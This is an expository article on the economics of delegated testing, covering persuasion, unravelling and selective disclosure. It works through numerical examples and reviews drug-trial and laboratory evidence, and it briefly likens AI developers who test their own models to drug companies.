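# Selective disclosure when an agent chooses the tests: what a principal gains from seeing the choice set, the test record or only the results

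## The delegated testing problem and what can be disclosed

In delegated testing, a *principal* must approve or reject something and relies on tests that an *agent* chooses and runs. This becomes a problem when the agent has its own stake in the decision, because an agent that wants approval has reason to pick easy tests and show only the ones that went well. Economists analyse the problem with game theory, mostly under the names of persuasion, voluntary disclosure and information design. Much of this work concerns whether the principal needs to see only results, or also the tests that the agent ran but did not report, or even the tests that it could have run but did not.

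Drug regulation is the usual example. A company runs trials of its drug, and a regulator decides whether the drug may enter or stay on the market. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, cites as motivation the accusations that GlaxoSmithKline withheld data linking its antidepressant Paxil to suicidal behaviour in teenagers. Legal duties to report have not ended the practice. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a count of 4,209 trials whose sponsors owed results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019, of which only about 41% met the one-year deadline. An AI developer that tests its own model, or hires an outside evaluator to do so, is in the same position as the drug company when a regulator or a customer relies on the results.

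### The state, the evidence and the approval threshold

In these models, neither player can directly observe the *state of the world*, which here is whether the drug is safe. Both start with the same probability that it is safe, called the prior. A *test* is a procedure whose result is more likely in some states than in others, and the players use Bayes' rule to turn a result into a revised probability, called the posterior. Most of the models also assume *verifiable evidence*, which the agent can withhold but not forge. Dai and colleagues note that outright falsification of data is less common than hiding or delaying it, and typically draws harsher penalties.

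A player's *approval threshold* is the lowest probability of the good state at which that player wants approval. In Herresthal's model, the regulator and the company agree on what to do once they know the state, since neither wants an unsafe drug on the market, but the company has the lower threshold. They disagree only when the probability that the drug is safe lies between the two thresholds. Many other models assume that the agent wants approval in every state, so its threshold is zero.

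A small numerical example will serve throughout. A system is safe or unsafe with probability 0.5 each. Approval pays the principal +2 if the system is safe and −3 if it is unsafe; rejection pays her nothing. At a probability p of safety, approval is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) to her, which reaches zero at p = 0.6, so her threshold is 0.6. The agent wants approval in either state. One test is available, and a safe system passes it with probability 0.9, an unsafe one with probability 0.4. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

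(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69,

and the principal approves. After a failure the probability of safety drops to 0.05 / 0.35, or 0.14, and she rejects.

Without a test, the principal would reject and get zero. If she approves on a pass, she gains 2 in the 45% of cases where the system is safe and passes, and loses 3 in the 20% where it is unsafe and passes, so the test is worth 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 to her. Knowing for certain whether the system is safe would be worth 1.00. The 0.30 assumes an honest test, meaning that the agent ran only this test and would have reported a failure as readily as a pass, and that the principal knows this.

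### Four things an agent can disclose

"Transparency about testing" can refer to at least four different things.

| What the agent discloses | What the principal wants to know | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Selected results | What did the tests that I am shown find? | The system passed. |
| The design of the test behind each result | How likely was this result from a safe system, and from an unsafe one? | Safe systems pass with probability 0.9, unsafe ones with 0.4. |
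| The whole test record | What else did the agent run, and how did it turn out? | The agent ran two tests. The system passed one and failed the other. |
| The choice set | What could the agent have run? | The agent had the means to run two tests at most. |

Whether the principal should accept a system after a pass depends on what else she learns. If the design turns out to be laxer than she thought, and unsafe systems pass with probability 0.8, the probability of safety after a pass is 0.53 and she should reject. If instead the design is as stated but the record contains a failure as well as the pass, and the two results are independent given the state, a safe system produces that pair with probability 0.9 × 0.1 and an unsafe one with probability 0.4 × 0.6. The probability of safety is then 0.27.

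A principal can have any one of these without the rest. In Shishkin's *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (2022), a certificate always carries a description of the test that produced it, and the agent cannot falsify that description, so anyone who sees the result also sees the design. But in the version Shishkin calls covert, a principal who receives no certificate does not know which test the agent chose. Herresthal's regime of hidden testing gives the principal the choice set without the record. She knows the deadline, and so how much testing the company had time for, but not when the company stopped or what it found. A trial registry does roughly the reverse, since it can list every trial a company ran without showing how many more it could have run. A complete list of passes and failures on proprietary tests is a record without designs, so an outsider cannot work out from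 it how hard any of the tests was.

### Unravelling, and when it fails

Two articles from 1981 showed that, under certain conditions, an agent gains nothing by hiding bad results, even though results-only disclosure seems to encourage it.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or say something vague, but he may not lie. A seller with 100 apples states the number, because buyers would otherwise pay him only for an average box. Silence can then come only from sellers with 99 or fewer. The seller with 99 speaks up too, because he would otherwise get the price of an average box among those that remain. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it continues until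 silence can only mean an empty box. Buyers also take a vague statement such as "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds N pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but misreport none. His proof does without the descent from the top. Write θ for the product's quality, x for the data that the salesman holds and r(x) for the report he makes. He could always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would:

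E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

Averaged over all the data he might have held, however, both sides equal the buyer's initial estimate, because a rational buyer is right on average. If one quantity is never larger than another and the two have the same average, they must be equal, so no report leaves the buyer with a better impression than the full data would have.

In the running example, if the principal knows that the agent has run exactly one test and has the result, she will take silence to mean that the test failed, so the agent gains nothing by hiding a failure.

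The argument depends on the principal knowing what the agent holds. Grossman explicitly assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom remarked that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested letting N, the number of results the agent holds, be a random number that nobody could check, but he did not pursue the idea. This omission matters a lot for delegated testing, because an outsider can seldom verify N.

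Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the related question of why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the firm's share price but not change its future earnings. In one of his explanations, which became the standard exception to unravelling, a manager may have no information and cannot prove having none, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

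Suppose the prior in the running example is 0.8 instead of 0.5, so that the principal approves unless she learns something bad. A pass now raises the probability of safety to 0.90, and a failure lowers it to 0.40, which is below her threshold. Suppose also that the agent has a result by the time of the decision with probability 0.7, and says nothing if the system failed. Out of 1,000 systems, 300 have no result, of which 240 are safe, and 140 failed, of which 56 are safe. The principal hears nothing about either group, so the probability of safety given silence is 296/440, or 0.67. She approves, even though she knows that agents hide failures. Compared with seeing every result that exists, she loses 0.14 per system on average.

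The concealment works as long as the chance that the agent holds a result is at most five in six. Above that, the principal finds silence too suspicious and rejects, which also hurts agents that have no result to show. Outside news can also make concealment fail. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, argue that when investors learn of bad news on their own, managers may release information they had been withholding to show that matters are less bad than feared.

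At the original prior of 0.5, the principal rejects an agent that stays silent, so the agent gains nothing by hiding the result of a single test. The danger at this prior is that the agent shows a pass without revealing how many other tests failed.

### When one test is more informative than another

Comparing disclosure rules requires a way to rank information, and the usual one comes from the statistician David Blackwell. Test A is more informative than test B if a person could reproduce B by running A and then scrambling the result with a random device that ignores the true state. Economists call this scrambling *garbling*. If a coin flip turns half of all failures into passes on the test in the running example, safe systems pass with probability 0.95 and unsafe ones with probability 0.70. The posterior after a pass is then 0.58, so the test is useless to a principal with a threshold of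 0.6. Blackwell's theorem states that A is more informative than B exactly when every decision maker, whatever her prior and payoffs, does at least as well with A as with B.

That requirement is severe, and for many pairs of tests, neither meets it relative to the other. For example, a strict test might pass half of safe systems and no unsafe ones, while a lenient test passes all safe systems and half of unsafe ones. For the principal of the running example, the strict test is worth 0.50 and the lenient one 0.25. A principal who loses only 1 when she approves an unsafe system would approve with no test and expect 0.50. The strict test adds nothing for her, because a failure leaves her indifferent between approving and rejecting, whereas the lenient test raises her payoff to 0.75. Neither test is better for every principal, so a principal cannot simply instruct an agent to use "the most informative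 test" unless Blackwell's order ranks the available tests.

His ranking places the whole record at least as high as selected results, which are a garbling of it because the agent turns the record into a report without knowing the state. If the tests are fixed, a principal can therefore never lose by seeing the record, since she is free to ignore it. Fuller disclosure can harm her only by changing the agent's testing, and Herresthal finds conditions under which this happens.

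### The commitment payoff

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an agent can keep its advantage even if it publicly announces one test and commits to showing the result, whatever it is.

"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. With no investigation, she always acquits. An investigation that reveals the truth leads to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation, which always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Guilty defendants then account for incriminating results in 30% of cases and innocent defendants in another 30% (0.7 × 3/7), so an incriminating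 result puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5. The judge convicts 60% of the time, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average 0.3 across the possible results, and the prosecutor gets more convictions by never raising her belief above the 0.5 needed to convict.

The *commitment payoff* is the most an agent can obtain in this way by binding itself to one public test and to showing its result. If the agent in the running example could design any test, it would choose one that every safe system and two-thirds of unsafe systems pass. A pass would put the probability of safety at exactly 0.6, and the principal would approve in 83% of cases, compared with 65% under the honest test. Her expected gain would fall from 0.30 to zero, because she would be indifferent between approving and rejecting every time she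 approved.

Real agents have a limited choice of tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow allow for this by treating the result of the most informative available test as the truth, so the agent chooses only how much to garble it. If the test in the running example is the most informative one available, the agent does best by turning three-eighths of failures into passes. The principal then approves in 78% of cases and again gains nothing. The commitment payoff therefore depends on the choice set.

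Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication between the same two players gives the agent a higher payoff, so the commitment payoff is an upper bound for other disclosure rules. If the principal knows which test the agent chose and the evidence is verifiable, the outcomes are the same whether the agent commits to publishing the result or is free to conceal it. Shishkin attributes this to unravelling, which applies once the principal knows that the agent holds the evidence.

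Kamenica and Gentzkow point to registered drug trials as a close real-world match for their model, because the company must register the design before it gathers any data and departing from it invalidates the study. But registering one trial does not stop a company from running others. Dai and colleagues study an agent that commits to a public test and can then run more tests in private. Whether the agent can still reach the commitment payoff depends partly on whether the principal knows how many private tests it could run.

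## How to read a result picked from several

Suppose the agent in the running example runs n tests, whose results are independent given the state. If any tests pass, the agent shows one pass and doesn't mention the other tests. Suppose also that the principal knows n and this reporting rule.

The agent then has a pass to show unless the system fails every test. A safe system fails all n tests with probability 0.1ⁿ, and an unsafe one with probability 0.6ⁿ. At a prior of 0.5, the probability of safety after one displayed pass is therefore

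(1 − 0.1ⁿ) / [(1 − 0.1ⁿ) + (1 − 0.6ⁿ)].

This comes to 0.69 for one test, 0.61 for two, 0.56 for three and 0.52 for five. The principal's threshold is 0.6, so a pass justifies approval only if the agent ran one or two tests. With five tests, an unsafe system has a 92% chance of passing at least once, so a pass hardly distinguishes it from a safe one.

A second test raises the agent's chance of approval from 65% to 82% and cuts the principal's expected gain from 0.30 to 0.03. If the agent runs a third test and the principal knows about it, the principal rejects every system. The agent would therefore do better with one test than with three, provided it could prove that it had run only one.

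Selection also makes the absence of a pass stronger evidence against safety. If an agent that ran one test has no pass to show, the probability of safety is 0.14. If it ran two, the probability is 0.03, and if it ran five, about one in 10,000. This stronger evidence can help a principal who is inclined to approve. With a prior of 0.9, a failure on a single test lowers the probability of safety to 0.6, which leaves her indifferent, so the test is worth nothing to her. If the agent runs two tests and shows a pass whenever it has one, the absence of a pass lowers the probability to 0.2. She rejects systems without a pass and gains 0.09 per system compared with approving everything.

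Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, found much the same pattern in a stylised model of clinical trials. A researcher privately treats one patient in each of two cities and reports only the better outcome. Each outcome is the sum of the patient's baseline health and the treatment's effect in that city, both of which are either 0 or 1. An evaluator accepts the treatment if its expected effect, averaged over the two cities, is at least her cost of accepting it.

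If all these values are equally likely, an outcome of 2 from a randomly chosen city raises the expected effect from 0.5 to 0.75, and an outcome of 0 lowers it to 0.25. When the researcher picks the better of two outcomes, a 2 raises the expected effect only to 0.71, while a 0 lowers it to zero. The evaluator loses from this selection if her cost is between 0.67 and 0.75. She gains at most lower costs, but not between 0.33 and 0.40. If her cost is between 0.71 and 0.75, the researcher loses as well, because even a 2 no longer persuades her. The paper calls this a credibility crisis. Both would be better off if the researcher could commit to not picking, but if the evaluator believed such a promise, the researcher would have a reason to break it.

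The effect also depends on what the researcher picks. In another version of the model, the researcher knows something about patients' baseline health and uses it to choose the healthier one for treatment. This helps a demanding evaluator because healthier patients are more likely to reach an outcome of 2 when the treatment works, and only a working treatment can produce a 2.

### When the best score tells more than a random one

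When tests produce a score instead of a pass or a failure, as many do, selection can help even a principal who is not inclined to approve. Suppose each score equals the system's true quality plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best of five scores then exceeds the true quality by 1.16 on average. A principal who knows that the agent ran five tests can subtract 1.16 from the best score. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of only 0.67, because the highest of several normal draws varies less than a single draw.

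She can therefore separate good systems from bad ones better than with one random score. Suppose an unsafe system has a quality of 0 and a safe one has a quality of 1. If she sets the passing score in each case so that 10% of unsafe systems pass, 39% of safe systems pass on one random score and 56% pass on the best of five.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out when this happens in general. In its model, the agent sees n results and must show the principal a fixed number of them. The agent shows the highest, because the principal responds more favorably to higher scores even when she knows how they were selected. The paper compares her payoff with her payoff from seeing the same number of results chosen at random.

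Whether selection helps the principal depends on how the noise behaves at the top of its range. Selection helps if very lucky draws are rare enough that the best of several usually falls in a narrow range. It hurts if the upper tail is thicker, because the best score then depends more on occasional extreme luck. The dividing line is the Gumbel distribution, under which noise is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The best of n Gumbel draws has exactly the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by log n, so a principal who knows n can subtract log n and be as well off as with one random score. Normal noise has a thinner upper tail than Gumbel noise, and exponential noise has a thicker one.

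Suppose the principal sees a single score with additive noise and prefers higher actions, such as approving instead of rejecting, when quality is higher. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. More tests help her, whatever her prior and payoffs, if and only if −log F is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm bends downwards. More tests hurt her, again whatever her prior and payoffs, if and only if −log F is log-convex, meaning that its logarithm bends upwards.

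When the agent shows several results, or the noise is not simply added to quality, Di Tillio and colleagues use the *reverse hazard rate*. For a system of quality θ, this is

r(x|θ) = f(x|θ) / F(x|θ),

where f is the density of a single score and F is the probability of a score no higher than x. Take any two qualities θ′ > θ and look at the ratio r(x|θ′)/r(x|θ). If the ratio rises with x, the reverse hazard rate is *log-supermodular*, and the principal's payoff rises with the number of tests. If the ratio falls with x, the rate is *log-submodular*, and her payoff falls with the number of tests, provided that the highest possible score is the same at every quality.

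Taking the best of n scores raises F to the power n and multiplies the reverse hazard rate by n at every quality, so the ratio at any given score stays the same. But the principal now sees higher scores. If the ratio rises with the score, good and bad systems are easier to tell apart at these higher scores.

### The full record is better still

The gain from selection is relative to seeing the same number of random results, so it is no reason to prefer the best of five scores to all five. The table shows how much the principal in the running example gains per system, with a prior of 0.5 and her usual payoffs. In the two columns with scores, a safe system has quality 1, an unsafe one has quality 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

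| What the principal sees | Pass or fail | Score with normal noise | Score with exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random result | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| The best of five, and she knows it | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| The best of five, but she thinks it is the only one | −0.38 | 0.03 | −0.35 |
| All five results | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

With normal noise, the best of five scores is worth more to the principal than one random score, and it provides a little under half of the additional value that all five would. With exponential noise, the best score is worth less than half as much as a random one, although the principal could learn nearly everything from all five. Exponential noise is never negative, so a score below 1 proves that a system is unsafe, and an agent that shows only its best score withholds the low scores that could prove this.

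A principal might still ask for one selected result if reading and checking results takes her a lot of effort. Di Tillio and colleagues give the example of oral examinations for French teaching posts, in which a candidate draws two subjects and chooses the one to be examined on. The examiner hears only one answer but learns something about the candidate's knowledge of both subjects. In their model, if the noise is normally distributed and testing is a small enough burden for the agent, the principal does best to require a single result and let the agent pick it. She does better this way than by reading any number of random results or by letting the agent disclose as much as it likes. With free disclosure, unravelling leads the agent to disclose every result, and she has to read them all. She gains partly because the agent runs more tests when it can choose among them.

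The gain is modest even when the agent runs many tests. With normal noise, the best of n scores reveals the true quality as n grows, but very slowly. The best of 100 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.43, about the same as the average of five random scores. With some other kinds of noise, the principal never learns the true quality exactly, however many tests the agent runs. The outcome depends on the *hazard rate*, the density of the noise at a given value divided by the probability of a higher value. The best of very many scores reveals the true quality if and only if the hazard rate grows without limit towards the top of the range. Logistic noise looks much like normal noise and satisfies the condition for selection to help, but its hazard rate is bounded, so the best score never fully reveals the true quality.

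The result is also sensitive to small changes in the noise distribution. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, for noise with density proportional to exp(−|x|^γ), extreme selection reveals everything for any γ above 1, but not at γ = 1. No realistic amount of data would distinguish a γ of 1.01 from a γ of 1. A principal who expects to benefit from heavy selection is therefore relying on the shape of the extreme upper tail, where she has the fewest observations.

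Many real tests also have a top mark. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, prove that if there are finitely many possible results and a system of any quality can obtain each of them, selected results become worthless as n grows, because every agent can eventually fill its report with top marks. The pass/fail example is the simplest case. For small n, selection can still help, even on a scale with few marks, because a poor mark from an agent that has run several tests is strong evidence of a poor system.

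Finally, the agent must be choosing the best of a fixed number of scores. Suppose instead that it keeps testing until a score clears a bar, then shows that score without saying how many attempts it took. The principal then sees a random draw from the scores above the bar, which statisticians call a truncated observation. Di Tillio and colleagues show that raising the bar always hurts her when the noise is normal. In the example with normal noise and a bar at 1, the displayed score is worth 0.10 to her, compared with 0.26 for one random score and 0.45 for the best of five.

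### When the principal does not know the number of tests

So far the principal has known n, the number of tests the agent ran. Small doubts about n do little harm, because her payoff changes smoothly. Di Tillio and colleagues expect larger doubts to hurt her in most cases, but they leave the general effect as an open problem. In the normal example, the gain disappears quickly. If she thinks the agent is equally likely to have run one test or five, she does not know whether to subtract nothing or 1.16 from the reported score. The noise she faces then has a standard deviation of 1.03, slightly more than with a single random score.

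In the pass/fail example, the same doubt lowers the probability of safety after a pass to 0.59, so she rejects. She rejects even an agent that honestly ran one test, because other agents may have run several. That agent would like to prove it ran only one test, while an agent that ran five would like to hide the number, so disclosing the number of tests is itself a strategic choice.

A principal may also not suspect selection, which can affect even very large studies. Di Tillio and colleagues cite Hunt Allcott's work on 111 randomised trials of an American energy-saving programme, covering more than eight million people in total. The early trials tended to take place where the programme worked best, so they were a poor guide to its effect elsewhere.

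An unsuspecting principal always does worse than one who knows about the selection, but she can do better than she would with a random result. In the normal example, her payoffs make her cautious, and on one random score she rejects 46% of safe systems. If the agent secretly reports the better of two scores, she approves more unsafe systems but also many of the safe ones she would have rejected, and her gain rises from 0.26 to 0.29. With the best of five scores, it falls to 0.03. As the number of scores grows further, she ends up approving every system and loses 0.50 per system.

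### How people read selected evidence in the laboratory

These calculations assume a principal who applies Bayes' rule and correctly anticipates what the agent will do. Farina and colleagues tested how closely people come to this in an experiment with 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University. About half played agents and the rest played principals. They played 30 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last 15.

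In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The agent saw the colour of the urn and n balls drawn from it, and could show the principal up to k of them, unaltered. The principal then stated how likely the urn was to be red. The agent earned more the higher the stated probability was, and the principal earned more the closer it was to the truth. Everyone knew n and k.

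The six treatments combined two values of k (1 and 3) with three values of n (k, 10 and 50). When n equals k, an agent can conceal a bad ball but has no better one to replace it with. When n is larger, the agent can also select which balls to show. The design can therefore compare concealment with selection, which earlier experiments had mostly studied separately.

Agents behaved largely as the theory predicts. When n equalled k, they showed only about 65% of the balls they could have shown. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they used at least 95% of their allowance and filled it mostly with high letters. More than half of them followed the theoretical strategy in at least 80% of rounds. In the three treatments for which the paper's main text gives shares, between 9% and 18% of agents often held back good balls when the urn was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these agents deception-averse.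 Holding back good balls cost them money, and a company with a product awaiting approval might not be as reluctant to deceive.

Principals understood that they were seeing selected evidence. Their average guess after a single A was 82% when the agent had drawn one ball and 64% when it had drawn 50. But they did not discount the evidence enough. If every agent showed its best ball, an A picked from 50 would give almost no information about the urn, and the right guess would be 50%. Some agents had scruples about selecting, which made an A somewhat more informative, so the study compares principals' guesses with the best response to what agents actually did. For messages with similar letters, principals lowered their guesses by 17 to 28 percentage points when agents could select, but should have lowered them by 26 to 43. Depending on the treatment, they made between 64% and 80% of the necessary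 correction.

Concealment and selection led to errors of similar size. Principals overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 to 15 points when an agent that could not select balls showed none, and by 5 to 12 points when an agent showed as many selected balls as it was allowed. When an agent that could not select showed as many balls as it was allowed, principals were 5 points too high with one ball and 3 points too low with three. Selection caused more error overall because it was far more common. Nearly every message in the treatments with 10 or 50 balls was selected, whereas agents that could not select hid evidence only about a third of the time.

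A rule against concealment, requiring every agent to show exactly k results, therefore changes little when agents already show k and only choose which ones. Farina and colleagues estimate by simulation that even with one ball drawn and one to show, where concealment was the only problem, such a rule would raise the correlation between the urn's colour and the principal's guess from 0.32 to at most 0.34. In both the theory and the experiment, raising k for a given n makes the agents' messages more informative, although the measured improvement was negligible with 50 balls. Lowering n does not reliably make the messages more informative, because some selection can help.

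The table gives this correlation for all six treatments. A value of 1 would mean that principals always knew the colour, and a value of 0 would mean that they learned nothing. The middle column shows what an ideal reader could have learned from the messages agents actually sent.

| Balls shown and drawn | In theory | Ideal reader of the actual messages | Actual guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
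| Up to 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Up to 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Up to 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Up to 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Up to 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

### Who gained when agents could pick the test site

The other experiment measured what selection was worth to each side. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a paper also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, adapted the clinical-trial model of 2017 for a laboratory in Montreal. Each project had two bins of 50 balls each, and each bin was equally likely to be all red or all blue. The project was worth one point per red ball to the principal, so 0, 50 or 100 points. The agent chose one bin to open, both players saw its colour, and the principal then either carried out the project or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The agent earned 100 points if the principal carried out the project and nothing otherwise.

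In the first 30 rounds, the agent chose which bin to open without knowing the colour of either. In the next 30, it first learned the colour of one bin. An agent that wants approval should open that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue, and agents did so 84% of the time. A red bin is then weaker evidence for the project, so the project's expected value is 67 points, compared with 75 when the agent chose blindly. After a blue bin, the expected value is zero, compared with 25 points when the agent chose blindly.

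A principal with 40 points to give up should accept after red and refuse after blue, whether or not the agent chose blindly. With 70 points to give up, she should accept after red if the agent chose blindly and refuse if it did not. With 10 points to give up, she should accept even after blue if the agent chose blindly, but refuse after blue if it did not.

Principals adjusted in the right direction, but by far too little. With 70 points at stake, they accepted after a red bin 51% of the time when the agent chose blindly and 46% of the time when it did not. With 10 points at stake, acceptance after a blue bin fell from 60% to 43%. In theory, both rates should have fallen from 100% to zero. Neither change is statistically significant.

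A separate group of 18 principals played against a computer that always followed the selective strategy. Their acceptance rate fell from 65% to 46% after a red bin with 70 points at stake, and from 88% to 37% after a blue bin with 10 points at stake. Both drops are statistically significant. Principals who faced human agents may therefore have struggled partly because they were unsure what those agents were doing. But the evidence is thin because only 18 principals faced human agents, and the selective rounds always came second, so practice may explain some of the changes.

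Degan and colleagues then calculated each side's expected earnings from how people had behaved, which removed the luck of particular draws. In theory, being able to select should hurt agents when the principal has 10 or 70 points at stake, because she discounts what they show her. But when they could select, their chance of acceptance stayed at about 75% with 10 points at stake, and rose from 59% to 65% with 40 and from 29% to 34% with 70.

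Selection helped principals when they leaned towards acceptance or were close to neutral, and hurt them when they leaned against it, as the theory predicts. It raised their expected earnings from 46.2 to 48.2 points when they had 10 at stake and from 54.2 to 57.3 when they had 40. With 70 at stake, their earnings fell from 69.9 to 68.4, so they would have done better to refuse every project and keep the 70.

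### How much of the gain survives imperfect discounting

In the Montreal experiment, the clearest gain for principals, with 40 points at stake, came where the right decision did not depend on noticing the selection. The urn experiment directly tests the harder case, where it does. In theory, seeing three balls picked from ten instead of three random ones raises the correlation between the principal's guesses and the truth from 0.69 to 0.84. Agents delivered most of this improvement, since the correlation for an ideal reader of their messages would have risen from 0.73 to 0.82. The correlation for the principals' actual guesses rose from 0.59 to 0.62, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They made little use of the better information, although they knew exactly how many balls the agent had drawn.

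Farina and colleagues can explain the pattern of errors by assuming that some principals discount correctly while others take whatever they see at face value. Suppose about a third of principals are credulous in this way, which roughly matches the size of the missing correction. With normal noise, the best of five scores is then worth about 0.31 on average, because it is worth 0.45 to a principal who discounts and 0.03 to one who does not. That is still more than the 0.26 from a random score, but the gain is only a quarter of what it would be if every principal discounted. In the pass/fail example, principals who discount reject the system and get nothing, and the credulous third lose 0.38 each.

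## What changes when the principal learns which tests were possible

Suppose the agent in the running example can run either one test or five, with equal probability. The agent knows which, but the principal knows only the odds. The agent runs every test it can and may show as many of the results as it likes. The principal announces in advance what evidence she will accept.

A safe system passes at least four of five tests with probability 0.92, and an unsafe one with probability 0.09. The table groups 1,000 systems by the results their agents hold. The last column gives the principal's total gain if she approves every system in the row, counting +2 for each safe system and −3 for each unsafe one.

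| Results the agent holds | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Gain from approving all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, passed | 225 | 100 | +150 |
| One test, failed | 25 | 150 | −400 |
| Five tests, four or five passed | 230 | 22 | +394 |
| Five tests, one to three passed | 20 | 209 | −586 |
| Five tests, none passed | 0 | 19 | −58 |

If the principal could tell these rows apart, she would approve the two with a positive gain and earn 544 in total, or 0.54 per system.

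If the principal sees only the results and accepts a single pass as enough, she approves all the systems in the first, third and fourth rows and loses 42, or 0.04 per system.

If the principal requires more than one pass, she rejects every one-test agent. A rule that requires two passes is worth about zero per system, three passes 0.26, four passes 0.39 and five passes 0.29. Choosing among these rules at random would only average their values, so her best rule is to approve on four or more passes.

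The principal would follow this rule even if she had not announced it. Suppose five-test agents with one to three passes show one pass, hoping she will approve anyway. Then 245 safe systems and 309 unsafe ones show a single pass, so the probability that such a system is safe is 0.44, and she rejects it.

### The agents that had nothing to hide

If the principal learns each agent's capacity, she can approve one-test agents on their single pass and still require four passes from the others. Her gain rises from 0.39 to 0.54 per system, and the share of systems approved rises from 25% to 58%. The whole increase in her gain comes from the 325 systems in the first row, whose agents had already disclosed all their results but could not prove that there were no others. No agent loses, because five-test agents face the same standard as before.

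Because of unravelling, the principal also does as well as if she saw the whole test record.

An agent can prove that its capacity is at least five by showing five results, but results cannot prove that it could not have run more tests. The principal also cannot rely on agents to report their capacity truthfully. If she applied the new rule to the capacity they claimed, every five-test agent with one to three passes would claim a capacity of one. She needs independent evidence of capacity or a mechanism that gives agents a reason to reveal it truthfully.

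If most agents can run only one test, the principal's gain comes instead from catching hidden failures. Once one-test agents make up about 80% of agents, she does better to accept a single pass, even though five-test agents abuse this rule. At 90%, the rule is worth 0.23 per system to her, and learning how many tests each agent can run raises this to 0.35. One-test agents are then approved as often as before, while the approval rate for five-test agents falls from 96% to 50%.

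In both cases, the principal cannot lose by learning the agent's capacity, because the test design is fixed and the agent runs as many tests as it can. An agent that designs its own tests, however, can respond to what the principal knows.

### An agent that designs its own tests

Dai and colleagues study an agent that can design any test. The agent first announces a public test, and both players see the result. It then learns how many more tests it can run in private. It runs these one at a time, choosing each based on earlier results, and shows the principal whichever ones it chooses. The principal sees the design and result of each test she is shown, and nothing about the others. The agent cares only about the principal's action, not about the state.

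The model fits a drug company that must register and report the trials it runs before approval but has more discretion over later ones. Dai and colleagues cite Merck, which delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

The paper's main example has three actions, which pay the agent 0, 2 and 3. In a licensing decision, these could be rejection, a restricted licence and a full licence. The principal prefers to reject if the probability of safety is below 1/3, grant a restricted licence if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and grant a full licence if it is above 2/3.

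When the prior probability of safety is 0.2 and the public test reveals the truth, the agent gets a full licence 20% of the time, so its *full-disclosure payoff* is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. It does better with a test that every safe system and half of unsafe ones pass. A system then passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and one that passes is safe with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, just enough for a restricted licence. The agent's payoff is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is its commitment payoff because no other test gives more. For example, with a test strict enough for a full licence, a system that passes would be safe with probability 2/3, but only 30% of systems would pass, so the payoff would be 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

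Dai and colleagues give the principal's thresholds but not her payoffs. The same thresholds result if her payoff from a restricted licence is +2 for a safe system and −1 for an unsafe one, and her payoff from a full licence is +3 and −3. She then gains 0.6 from a test that reveals whether the system is safe. She gains nothing from the agent's preferred test, because whenever it leads her to grant a licence, she would do equally well by refusing.

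### How a known capacity proves that nothing is hidden

Suppose the principal knows that the agent can run exactly three more tests after the public one. The agent can run three that reveal nothing, such as coin tosses, and show her all three results. She then knows that the agent hasn't hidden a test, so she takes the public result at face value.

In the running example, the principal does not approve if she knows that the agent ran three tests and showed her one pass. If the agent could replace two of the tests with coin tosses and show her every result, she would approve whenever the remaining test was a pass, and the agent's chance of approval would return to 65%.

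Dai and colleagues use this argument in their first proposition, which concerns *equilibria*, meaning combinations of strategies and beliefs in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy. A game may have several. The proposition has two parts:

1. Whatever the principal believes about capacity, the agent's payoff in every equilibrium lies between its full-disclosure payoff and its commitment payoff.
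2. If she knows the capacity exactly, the agent gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

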